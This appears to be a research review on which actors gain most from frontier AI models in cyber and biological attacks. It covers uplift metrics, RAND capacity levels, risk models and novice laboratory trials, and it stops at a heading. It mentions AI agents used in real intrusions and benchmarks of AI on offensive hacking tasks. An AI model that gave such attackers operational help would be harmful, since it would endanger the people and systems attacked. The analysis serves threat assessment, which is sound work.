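# Who gains most from frontier AI models, and what that means for threat assessment

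## What uplift means, and the rival answers to who gains most

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system that matches or beats the most capable systems of its time. People use them to write software, search the scientific literature, plan experiments and carry out long tasks on a computer. The same abilities can help someone break into a company's network or work towards a biological weapon. Researchers who study these dangers call a user's gain from a model "uplift". Some users gain more than others, and the differences matter for security because a government that expects attacks from thousands of unskilled individuals will prepare differently from one that expects them from a foreign intelligence service.

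Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argues in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that AI has closed the gap in labour and tools between state operations and individuals. One of its headings is "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, 2026), published two months earlier, instead emphasises that today's AI systems "all do better in the hands of skilled attackers". Both claims can be true, because Anthropic's is about the least skill that a serious attack now requires, while the essay's is about who gets furthest with the same model. The essay also grants that the systems increasingly act on their own with minimal prompting.

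A single incident can support both readings. In the autumn of 2026 an attacker with AI agents broke into seven South Korean financial institutions and took the personal data of about 68,000 people. South Korea's president warned that AI now lets people without any particular skill hack easily. An official at the country's Financial Security Institute emphasised the hacker's role, saying that the AI was a tool and had not acted on its own. Kaplan (2026), in *AI multiplies attackers’ expertise while defenders are still short on talent*, sided with the official. He runs a security company that sells the work of skilled human testers, and his description of what the attacker did (picking the targets, aiming the agents, asking where the data might sell) fits the president's view at least as well. His better evidence is a benchmark of six AI systems on realistic corporate networks. The best system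 succeeded at 16.1 per cent of web attack tasks alone, and at 33 per cent with concrete guidance of the kind an experienced operator would give. Expertise could therefore still matter a great deal, though the benchmark tested the effect of giving the AI guidance and did not compare skilled people with unskilled ones.

### Uplift as a comparison

Uplift is how much more a person or group can do with an AI model than without it. Its size depends on what "without it" means. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, describes the usual design, in which one group works with AI and a control group works without it but keeps basic internet access. That baseline has become harder to maintain because search engines now build AI into their results, and a participant in the control group can go home and ask a commercial chatbot. Both give the control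 group some of the help being tested, which tends to shrink the measured uplift.

Internet search is also the wrong baseline for some users. A scientist in a government laboratory can ask a colleague, so a model that greatly helps someone who otherwise has only a search engine may add little there. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, therefore focuses on the risk a model adds beyond the tools an actor already has.

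"Uplift" has several meanings. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that AI safety researchers tend to mean a gain that creates or amplifies risk, while people who study human performance mean any gain. It proposes naming four things every time: the AI system, the human outcome, the population and the alternative. Anthropic uses the word to mean how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than they would have without it, judged by speed, scale and depth. Investigators who find an attack after the fact have no control group, so they have to estimate how much harm the attacker would have caused without AI.

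A study's choice of task and imagined user can determine its result before the experiment begins. In the exercise behind *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), volunteers without AI mostly managed the work, which left a model little room to help. The same paper suggests that for a low-skilled person acting alone to cause a public disturbance, the relevant outcome might be completing the task with poor equipment and supplies. That measure would make little sense for a better-equipped group.

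Who gains most also depends on how uplift is calculated. Suppose a novice, someone with little or no training in the field, succeeds at a task 2 times in 100 with internet search and 8 times in 100 with a model. An expert, someone with professional or doctoral-level training, goes from 50 times in 100 to 80. Relative uplift, the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, is 4 for the novice and 1.6 for the expert. Absolute uplift, the success rate with AI minus the rate without it, is 6 percentage points for the novice and 30 for the expert. The novice therefore gains more in relative terms and the expert gains more in absolute terms. When both use the model, the expert still succeeds ten times as often.

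Absolute uplift equals *p*(*R* − 1), where *p* is the success rate without AI and *R* is the relative uplift, so a large relative uplift can still be a small absolute one if the starting rate is tiny. Relative uplift is undefined for someone who never succeeded without AI, because calculating it means dividing by zero. An expert who already succeeds 95% of the time can gain at most 5 percentage points, however good the model is.

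Researchers also measure uplift in time. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a human study by the American research organisation RAND, found that novices who completed a computer security challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without, saving a little over half the time. Technical participants were 1.4 times faster, saving under a third. The result was not statistically significant, and the figures leave out everyone who gave up.

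### Floors, ceilings and agents

A model raises the floor when it helps the least able reach ordinary competence, and raises the ceiling when it helps the most able do what nobody could do before. In computer security, ready-made attack tools raised the floor long before AI. They let "script kiddies", people with little understanding of computers, run attacks that others had written. As those tools spread, the number of possible attackers grew, and the Schneier on Security essay predicts that AI will continue that process much faster. CSIS gives a biological example of raising the ceiling. In 2026 researchers used specialised AI models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, tested nearly 300 of them, and recovered 16 that worked. The project needed expert staff, specially adapted models and extensive laboratory testing, so a novice with the same models would not have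 got far.

The skill a user needs depends on whether the model works as a chatbot or as an agent. A chatbot answers questions, so the user has to know what to ask, carry out the advice, notice when something has gone wrong and describe the fault clearly. An agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools, reading the results and trying again. The software that connects the model to those tools is called scaffolding. An agent can therefore do much of the work that used to require a trained person.

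RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* revisits a set of security exercises that most people had failed in earlier research. Novices and technically trained participants who used the frontier models of August 2025 as chatbots found the harder exercises very difficult, even with eight hours to work. Users with no security expertise can now solve all of the exercises in under an hour with a commercial coding agent. A trial of chatbots from 2025 is therefore a poor guide to what a novice can do on a computer at the end of 2026. It is less out of date for laboratory work, where somebody still has to handle the materials.

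### The actors and the five levels of capacity

The debate concerns four kinds of user. Individual novices work alone and lack training. Small applied teams, such as ransomware gangs or start-ups that test their clients' defences, consist of a few skilled people who build working tools or operations around a model they did not train. Large firms have specialist departments, budgets and direct dealings with AI developers. States act through their armed forces, intelligence services and state-linked laboratories, which are AI developers or research bodies that a government owns, directs or can call on.

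The boundaries between these groups are unclear, particularly for people who work alone. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* describes a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in which one capable operator used two commercial AI tools and directed every stage. Although that person worked alone, they belong with the small applied teams rather than the novices because of their skill.

Risk analysts often sort attackers by resources instead. RAND (2024), in a study of how to protect AI models from theft, divided cyber operations into five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, kept the definitions, which set an approximate upper limit for each level:

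| Level | People | Time | Budget | Starting position | Typical operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with some limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the target | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted attempts |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access | Individual professional hackers; low-priority work by capable groups |
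| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure, no access | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies; also insiders, who have fewer resources but real access |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, state resources such as legal cover | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
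| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

The levels describe operations, not organisations. A capable criminal group is running an OC2 operation when it attacks at random, and the leading cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year but reserve OC5 for a handful of operations. RAND treats the levels as points on a continuum, and each level includes the capacities of those below it. The budget rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3. Even OC1 allows for some professional expertise, so a true novice sits towards the bottom of it.

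We can use the scale to ask a concrete question about uplift, which is whether an OC1 operation with a model can now do what used to take OC3. Models replace people and hours more easily than the other resources in the table. For example, no model gives a lone user legal cover or the power to intercept a country's communications. The scale also has no column for laboratories or materials, so it applies only loosely to biology.

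### Four answers

The case for novices is that they start with the least skill and so have the most to gain. *Offense at Scale*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for security risks, explains why gains by novices would undermine existing defences. Most threat models rely on "attacker scarcity", the assumption that few people can carry out expert attacks. A software company with 50 employees rarely faces an expert intrusion because those few people have more valuable targets, not because of its defences. If AI made that expertise widely available, the company would lose this protection.

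Small teams can reorganise their work around a new model in days without needing anyone's permission, and they know enough to use it well. CSIS makes a related case for mid-tier groups in cyber crime and espionage. Unskilled operators often cannot recognise the mistakes in a model's output, and the leading states have so far mostly used models to refine what they could already do. Groups in between can check the output, but before they had models they lacked the resources to work quickly and at scale. CSIS relies here on a judgement by the security company CrowdStrike, whose middle tier includes North Korean state groups as well as ransomware gangs, so the finding does not apply only to small teams.

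Large firms have the staff to use a model across a whole organisation, and they sometimes get access to it first. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, it restricted access to a select group of companies because of the model's computer security abilities. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, values such a head start because it gives defenders with the strongest closed models time to prepare before similar abilities spread without the safeguards. If large firms do gain most, the biggest gain may therefore go to defence.

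States have data, patience and money. RAND's 2024 study cites a United States defence budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, with a further $2.6 billion for training, and a remark by the FBI director implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers. States also reuse what they have built, so each further attack costs them far less than it would cost a newcomer. CSIS pictures the advantage as a ladder leading up to a gate, the point at which a given harm becomes feasible for a given actor. A state already has most of what it needs to reach that point, including things AI cannot supply, such as materials, facilities and authority. A small amount of help from AI may therefore enable a state to cause a harm that a novice with the same model will never be able to cause.

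Attempts to quantify uplift have not shown that any one group gains most overall. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) modelled nine kinds of cyber attack and found no uniform pattern of AI helping low-level or high-level attackers more. The paper separates three gains that are often lumped together as "uplift": a better chance that an attack succeeds, a larger number of attacks, and the ability to attack bigger and better-defended victims. A novice could gain most on one of these measures and an intelligence service on another.

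### From ability to threat

Knowing who gains most would not by itself identify the most dangerous actor. A threat assessment covers whether a particular actor wants to do harm (intent), is able to (capability), and can reach the target or the materials (opportunity). A writer in SecurityWeek calls this the "threat triangle" and compares it to rules of engagement that forbade action against anyone who did not display all three. UK Government Security tells organisations to list their possible attackers, from hacktivists and disgruntled employees to organised criminals, rate each from very low to very high, and record motivation and intent as well as capability.

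AI most directly increases capability. It can also widen opportunity, for instance by finding exposed computer systems faster than a person could, but it does not supply a pathogen or a laboratory. Intent is the hardest of the three to observe. MITRE's *Using Intent Based Indications and Warning to Prevent Terrorist Cyber Attacks* (2023) notes that malicious cyber tools were already becoming more available to every kind of attacker, and focuses on detecting a terrorist group's decision to use them. If that is right, a further gain in capability changes little until someone decides to use it.

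According to the Schneier on Security essay, any doctor knows how to poison someone and many virus researchers know how to make a biological weapon, but murderous doctors are rare because long training also instils an ethical code. If so, AI would give people the ability without the ethical training that used to come with it. The essay offers no figures for this, and a simpler explanation is that very few people in any line of work want to commit mass murder. On either explanation, the same uplift would be more dangerous if it went to a member of a violent sect than to a hospital pharmacist.

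The same reasoning can raise concern about actors who gain little. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, says its members' safety rules for cyber risk mostly concern low-skilled attackers and generally do not cover the most skilled and best-resourced groups. Those groups may get less immediate value from AI, and the Forum thinks they may pay more attention to international norms, but they could do the greatest harm. The Forum leaves open how to weigh a modest gain for many novice attackers against a gain that lets one actor carry out a very large attack.

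## Models of how each actor's gain turns into harm

Comparing a modest gain for many novices with a large gain for one capable group requires a common unit. Risk analysts usually choose expected harm per year:

*expected yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success*

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use an approach borrowed from older hazardous industries such as nuclear power. They begin with how often somebody starts an attack, how likely the whole sequence of steps is to succeed, and how much damage follows. They then split the frequency of attacks into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes per year.

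AI can change all four terms, including how many people try, but relative and absolute uplift in success rates measure only changes in the chance of success.

### An invented example

The figures in this table are invented, to show how the terms interact.

| Group | Actors | Attempts each per year | Success without AI | Success with AI | Damage per success | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
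| Novices | 10,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 1% | $20,000 | $1.8 million |
| Small teams | 200 | 5 | 10% | 20% | $500,000 | $50 million |
| States | 10 | 20 | 50% | 56% | $5 million | $60 million |

Together, the novices make 10,000 attempts a year. Without AI, 10 succeed and cause $200,000 of damage. With AI, 100 succeed and cause $2 million. The states make 200 attempts a year, and AI raises their successes from 100 to 112. Each of the 12 extra successes causes $5 million of damage, or $60 million in total.

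Each group leads on a different measure. Novices have the largest relative uplift, a factor of 10, compared with 2 for small teams and 1.12 for states. Small teams have the largest absolute uplift, at 10 percentage points, compared with 6 for states and 0.9 for novices, but states add the most harm.

The ranking by harm changes easily. If AI also doubled the number of novices to 20,000 and let each success do $500,000 of damage, novices would add about $99.8 million a year, more than either other group. Neither change alone would put them first. Doubling their number brings the added harm to $3.8 million, and the larger damage brings it to $49.8 million, just short of the small teams. The novices' success rate with AI is 1% in all these cases, so even a perfect measurement of it could not show which group adds the most harm.

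Tests of AI models mostly inform the success term. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes three main kinds of test: automated assessments, attempts by experts to misuse a model, and trials that compare people with and without access to it. It notes that each kind relies on different assumptions about the attacker. Estimates of how many people would try, how often, and how much harm victims would suffer have to come from crime data, intelligence or judgement.

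*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that offensive risk in computer security is often concentrated among a fairly small number of highly capable attackers who can find, adapt or build tools, while the defensive benefits of AI spread across a wide population. If that is right, a gain of a few percentage points for those attackers could matter more than a tenfold gain for everyone else.

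### Blocked steps

The chance of success is itself a product, because an attacker has to complete every required step:

*P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × … × P(step n | step n − 1)*

Each term after the first is the chance of completing a step given that the attacker completed the one before. In another invented case, an attack has five steps, and a novice has a 50% chance of completing each of the first four but only a 1% chance of completing the fifth. The overall chance of success is about 0.06%. If AI raises the chance for each of the four easier steps to 90%, the overall chance rises to about 0.66%. The relative uplift is more than 10, yet the novice still fails more than 99 times in 100, and even perfect help with those four steps could not raise the overall chance above 1%. Raising only the chance for the hard step, from 1% to 50%, would bring the overall chance to about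 3%.

An actor who is blocked at one step can sometimes complete it by a second method. If two independent methods have chances *a* and *b* of working, the chance that at least one works is *a* + *b* − *ab*. An AI model that opens up a new method can therefore greatly raise the actor's chance of completing the step, even if it doesn't improve the old method.

Many of the hard steps require more than information. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* points out that even with perfect knowledge, only large, state-like actors could acquire nuclear weapons, whereas a single person could exploit a flaw in a banking program. What people can do with biological knowledge depends on their money, time, equipment and hands-on skill, so the same information can be hazardous when a rogue state has it and harmless when a would-be bioterrorist does.

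### SaferAI's nine cyber models

Murray and colleagues, many of whom work at the AI risk organisation SaferAI, published nine cyber models in December 2025 that put numbers into this formula. They divided each attack into steps and estimated its yearly damage in dollars with no useful AI, with the best AI of October 2025, and with an AI able to solve every task in two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench is a set of 40 puzzles in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The best results at the time were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench.

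No data show how a benchmark score translates into a criminal's success rate, so the team relied on expert judgement. They ran a Delphi exercise, in which experts give estimates separately, discuss their disagreements and estimate again. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached took part. The exercise covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms, and even that required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, the team used simulated experts, prompting Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists, and had one human expert check the answers for implausible values.

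The table shows the direction of change with the best AI of October 2025, using the operational capacity levels from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the most capable states).

| Scenario | Attacker | Expected damage | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and email fraud | OC1 | Up, by the largest multiple | Up |
| Data theft and extortion | OC2 | Up | No improvement |
| Stealing logins for sale | OC2 | Up | Up |
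| Denial-of-service attacks | OC3 | Up | Up |
| Ransomware, small firms | OC3 | Up | Up |
| Ransomware, large firms | OC3 | Down | Up |
| Sabotage, small infrastructure | OC4 | Up | Up |
| Sabotage, large infrastructure | OC4 | Up | Up |
| Espionage | OC5 | Down | Down |

AI raised the modelled total risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest in the amateur phishing scenario, because the simulated experts thought AI could already research victims and write personalised emails. Otherwise, the attacker's level did not predict the size of the increase.

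In two scenarios, measuring only the chance of success would have given a misleading picture of harm. Data thieves became no more likely to succeed, but they made many more attacks, so expected damage rose. Gangs attacking large firms became more likely to succeed, but expected damage fell because the simulated experts lowered their estimate of the ransom payments.

No single one of the four terms drove the increase in every scenario, and attempts per actor was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts expected the risk of detection and a lack of infrastructure to hold attackers back. Two pairs of scenarios also tested whether AI lets attackers move on to bigger victims. There was little sign of this for ransomware, because more attackers went after small firms but the number attacking large ones hardly changed. For infrastructure, better AI drew more attackers towards large facilities,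 but successful attacks on them grew less than those on small ones.

The estimates were higher still for an AI that could solve every benchmark task. For example, the simulated experts predicted that 2025 AI could not meaningfully help with sophisticated attacks to sabotage large infrastructure, but that this stronger AI probably could.

The lack of a pattern across attackers is weaker evidence than it looks. Each level of attacker was paired with its own kind of attack, so a difference between OC1 phishing and OC5 espionage could come from either the attacker or the task. The team also kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to help noticeably, which makes seven out of nine less surprising. They left out combinations they considered unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure, but these are the cases that concern people who worry about novices. The method would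 work poorly for such cases anyway, because it can't make a comparison with the past when there were no past attacks.

The apparent fall in espionage is probably at least partly an artefact. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead or hinder skilled operators. But they also gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline's lopsided ones, which lowered the average even where they expected almost no change.

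On ransomware against small firms, the one scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts expected much larger increases in risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. They mostly agreed about probabilities but differed over quantities such as the number of attackers. The other eight models used only simulated experts, so they may understate the danger. Neither benchmark tests social engineering, so the largest gain in the study, for phishing, rests on a guess about how skill at hacking puzzles translates into skill at deception. The models also assume that attackers can get past any safeguards on the AI, and they leave out any new defences.

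Frontier models have since far exceeded the benchmark scores of October 2025, so the estimates for fully solved benchmarks are probably a better guide to the end of 2026 than those for "state of the art" AI. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers in either set.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) models how AI at the level of Anthropic's Mythos affects five tiers of attackers. For each tier, it estimates how many extra attempts AI causes and how often those attempts succeed. In the lower three tiers, the extra attempts succeed more often than attacks did before. In the top two, they succeed less often because AI draws less skilled people towards elite targets, and most of them fail.

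The paper expects little gain for state operations because they depend on rare access to the target, long-term stealth and strategic intent. Since this assumption is an input to the model, the low figure it produces is not evidence that states gain little. The paper also calculates extra attempts as a fraction of existing ones, and warns that fully autonomous attacks could let one actor make orders of magnitude more attempts. Attempts per actor, which was never the largest factor in SaferAI's models, could then become the most important of the four terms.

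### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

Deliberate biological attacks are too rare to supply good data for the formula, so researchers have relied more on theory. *Who Should We Fear More: Biohackers, Disgruntled Postdocs, or Bad Governments?* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) compares many poorly resourced people with a few powerful ones.

In this model, an actor must pass through *N* steps between intending an attack and causing a biological event. The chance of passing each step rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve, from low for weak actors to close to 100% for strong ones. The number of actors follows a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones. If the steps are equally hard and *n* actors with the same level of power each have a chance *p* of passing a step, the expected number of successes at that level is *n* × *p*^*N*.

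Sandberg and Nelson found that if an event occurred, the perpetrator would probably be a powerful actor, even though weaker actors are far more numerous. But as the number of steps falls, weaker actors can quickly become the more likely source.

In an invented example, 1,000 weak actors each have a 30% chance of passing each step, and one strong actor has a 90% chance. The strong actor is three times as likely to pass each step, so it is 3^*N* times as likely as any one weak actor to pass all *N* steps, but the weak actors outnumber it 1,000 to one. A success is therefore more likely to come from the weak actors if there are six steps (3^6 = 729), and from the strong actor if there are seven (3^7 = 2,187).

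AI could shift this balance by completing a step for everyone, which shortens the chain, or by making weak actors better at each step. With ten steps, the strong actor in the example is about 59 times as likely to be the source as all the weak actors together. If the weak actors' chance of success at each step rises from 30% to 45%, the two sides are almost equally likely to be the source. A modest gain can therefore compound into a large one if it applies to every step.

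AI may not help actors with every step. Sandberg and Nelson found that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on what actors can do. In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, Montague (2023) argues that establishing how a newly designed agent would spread in the real world is tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times harder than the steps before it. He concludes that only well-resourced actors who intend harm could produce a new agent with global consequences. Because he thinks AI does little to ease that step, he wants governments to look for the large research programmes it requires instead of restricting biotechnology for everyone.

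Montague presents this as a reply to Sandberg and Nelson, who he says believe that weak actors make up most of the danger. The main result in their abstract is nearly the opposite, so the disagreement is smaller than he suggests. His figures for difficulty are based on reasoning about ecosystems and laboratories, not measurement. The argument is also weaker for known pathogens, because their ability to spread is already established, although he expects existing vaccines and medical knowledge to help defenders against them.

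In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated the risk of an epidemic started by individuals or groups of up to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. In his main scenario, AI enables a further 10% of people with a STEM bachelor's degree to produce a known virus, and also helps attackers plan. The yearly probability of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1%, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13% for the higher figure, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six specialists and five forecasters with strong track records, who had seen a draft of his reasoning, estimated a rise from about 0.1% to 0.6%.

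Which group gains more in Righetti's inputs again depends on how uplift is measured. People with doctorates in laboratory biology go from a 20% chance of being able to do the work to 40%, which doubles their chance. The science graduates go from 1% to 11%, a smaller gain in percentage points but an elevenfold increase. There are also far more graduates, about 20 million compared with 150,000 doctorate holders. If we multiply out his central estimates, the doctorate holders account for roughly 70% of the risk without AI and about a fifth with it, while the graduates' share rises from about a fifth to about 60%.

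This change follows from a scenario that Righetti specified, and no trial has shown that an AI model has such an effect. He chose lone actors partly because they are among the least able today, which leaves AI more room to make a difference. His model excludes states and larger groups, so it cannot show whether the graduates would be more dangerous than a government.

Righetti also varied the inputs for the graduates, separately and together. Expected deaths stayed below 10,000 a year when their success rate rose to 10%, and below 33,000 when the proportion who would try rose to one in a million. Raising both inputs took the figure above 100,000.

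### Skill, ability and intent

How many people would try is therefore as important as how many could succeed. In an essay on his blog, Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that AI will also affect how many would try. He distinguishes skill, which people have to learn, from ability, which is what they can do. In 1998 seven members of the hacker group L0pht told a United States Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. To the extent that this was true, it was because of their skill. Script kiddies have ability without skill, and Schneier thinks they are often outsiders to the professional community who do not feel bound by its norms.

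In the formula, the number of actors is the number of people able to do harm multiplied by the proportion who are willing. If professional training makes people less willing, those with dangerous abilities have until now been an unusually safe group. AI would then add people who are more willing on average, so the number of attackers would grow faster than the number of people able to attack.

Righetti makes nearly the opposite assumption. In his baseline, about 0.3 per million people with laboratory biology doctorates would try to make a virus in a given year, compared with 0.03 per million science graduates and 0.01 per million others. He also doubles the rate for the two less trained groups in his AI scenario, reasoning that people may be more willing to try if they know AI improves their chances. The two positions are partly compatible, because Schneier considers who wants to do harm,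 while Righetti considers who would attempt one particular method. A violent person without training may choose another weapon. But if Righetti is right that willingness rises with ability, the number of attackers could grow faster than the number of capable people even if professional norms don't weaken.

The best-known test case is the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States. The FBI's suspect, Bruce Ivins, was an Army biodefence researcher, so if the investigators were right, the attacker had both the training and the intent. Swiss life scientists consulted for *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* pointed out that this was the only large-scale misuse of research so far, even though many of the tools had been available for years. A single case among so many trained people fits Schneier's view that such people seldom turn to harm, but it cannot show that training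 is the reason, because no comparable group of untrained people had the same ability.

The Swiss project also gives some reason to doubt that professional training teaches norms about misuse. Of the more than 30 academic institutes that took part, only one reported specific guidelines for responsible behaviour, although participants stressed that their strict biosafety rules covered many of the same concerns. The do-it-yourself biology community, whose members are the sort of outsiders Schneier describes, had written its own code of ethics.

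Screening during training could explain equally well why so few professionals commit murder. One reader of Schneier's essay commented that medical training demands years of self-control and gives teachers many chances to fail students they consider dangerous. The reader also cited Harold Shipman, a British doctor who murdered his patients, as proof that some get through. If training does screen people out, Schneier's warning still holds, because people can get help from an AI model without years of observation by teachers. If would-be mass murderers are rare in every occupation, giving more people the ability to kill would add far fewer attackers.

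Schneier's argument is strongest for computer crime, where script kiddies are a precedent. In biology, an outsider with a good adviser still lacks the materials and facilities that an insider uses every day. As long as these remain hard to get, a larger number of willing people would add less harm in biology than in computer crime.

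## Trials with people new to biology

Researchers can give outsiders the materials and facilities they lack, then test how much they can do with a good adviser. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people access to a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so many of these laboratory novices already knew some biology.

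This randomised controlled trial used chance to decide who worked with AI, so a difference between the groups too large to be luck should come from the AI. The 77 people in the AI group could use the internet and the mid-2025 models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet, and the organisers blocked their access to chatbots and AI search summaries. Everyone took safety training and a four-hour course on using AI models, but nobody taught them laboratory work. They received goals without instructions and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

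Five tasks, all using low-risk materials, modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome, which the team fixed in advance, was success at all three "core" tasks. The rates for individual tasks below come from a summary by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
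| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |

Four people with AI and five without it completed the core sequence. The P-value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either. Growing cells came closest (P = 0.059).

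### What nine completions can show

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. It depends on both how many people take part and how many succeed. Hong and colleagues planned their trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. At those rates, about 75 people in each group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting the difference. The experts and forecasters they surveyed also expected far more completions than the trial produced.

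Only 6.6% of the internet group finished, which made any effect of AI much harder to detect with the same number of people. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised that rate to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised it to about 17%. Two more finishers in the AI group would have put it ahead of the internet group.

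The trial is more informative about large absolute gains. A standard calculation from the raw counts gives a 95% interval from a loss of about 10 percentage points to a gain of about 7. Righetti, a co-author of the trial, had assumed a gain of 10 points for science graduates in his epidemic model. Mid-2025 chatbots do not seem to have produced a gain that large in this trial, although his scenario involved different people and a harder task.

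The team also fitted a statistical model to successes and failures on all five tasks, allowing for differences between tasks and between people. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. The model predicts that on a typical task of this kind, novices with AI would succeed about 1.4 times as often as novices without it. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have no effect or even make success less likely, and a fivefold gain looks very unlikely. The model gives an 85.5% probability of some benefit.

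The figure of 1.4 describes a single hypothetical task, so it does not mean that AI made novices 1.4 times as likely to make a virus. For the three core tasks together, the same model gave 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The participants also did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate steps into one project, and the organisers had simplified some of the steps.

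How far people got shows better signs of a benefit. When the team broke four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. (Active Site's summary counts the steps differently and gives 16 out of 17.) The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Among those who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of the AI group managed that task, compared with 62.5% of the internet group. This difference was statistically significant, but it was one of many comparisons and the team did not adjust for the number of tests. If AI mostly helps people get started, a trial longer than eight weeks might show more of them finishing.

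Five people with almost no experience, no teacher and no AI completed the whole core sequence. If success at assembling DNA and success at producing the virus had been unrelated, only 2% or 3% of each group would have managed both. A larger share managed all three tasks, most likely because a few participants were unusually able or persistent. An average gain is little guide to how much AI helps such people, who matter more to a threat assessment than the typical volunteer does. The team checked whether AI helped some participants more than others, by prior biology experience and by reasoning score, and found no sign that it did. They could check this only for growing cells, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks.

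### Ten people at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the pilot study from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, was far smaller. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day procedure with bacteria. Five used only the internet, and the other five also had ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model older than those in Hong's trial.

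On the first attempt, three of the five with AI finished, compared with one of the five without. After a second attempt the totals were four and three, and a laboratory analysis confirmed the intended product for three and two. (The paper's text and its results table disagree slightly about the second attempts, and these counts follow the table.)

If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a first-attempt gap at least this large favouring the AI group about a quarter of the time. With five people in each group, only a gap of four or more would pass the usual 5% test, so the study could detect an effect only if AI turned near-certain failure into near-certain success. The supervising scientists also helped anyone in either group who got stuck, which raised the number of people who finished and may have hidden part of any advantage AI gave.

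The pilot was still a useful test of the method, because it revealed problems that a larger trial could avoid. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with video and voice, which repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. Written advice from o1 seemed to fix this, but volunteers complained that its long answers slowed the work down.

The Los Alamos team recommend tasks that almost nobody can finish without AI, because their own procedure proved too easy. The task in Hong's trial was too hard, and when hardly anyone finishes in either group, a modest gain is hard to distinguish from chance. The most useful task is somewhere between the two in difficulty, but that level is hard to find in advance. Hong and colleagues had also run pilots, and they still expected almost three times as many completions without AI as they got.

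The Los Alamos researchers conclude that formal significance tests do not suit this kind of study. They would rather record every mistake at every stage, run a few large studies to find out where AI helps, and turn the steps where it does into cheap tests for each new AI model. This is a good way to learn how uplift happens, but it would not measure the size of the uplift, which risk models require as an input.

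### Much larger gains on the computer

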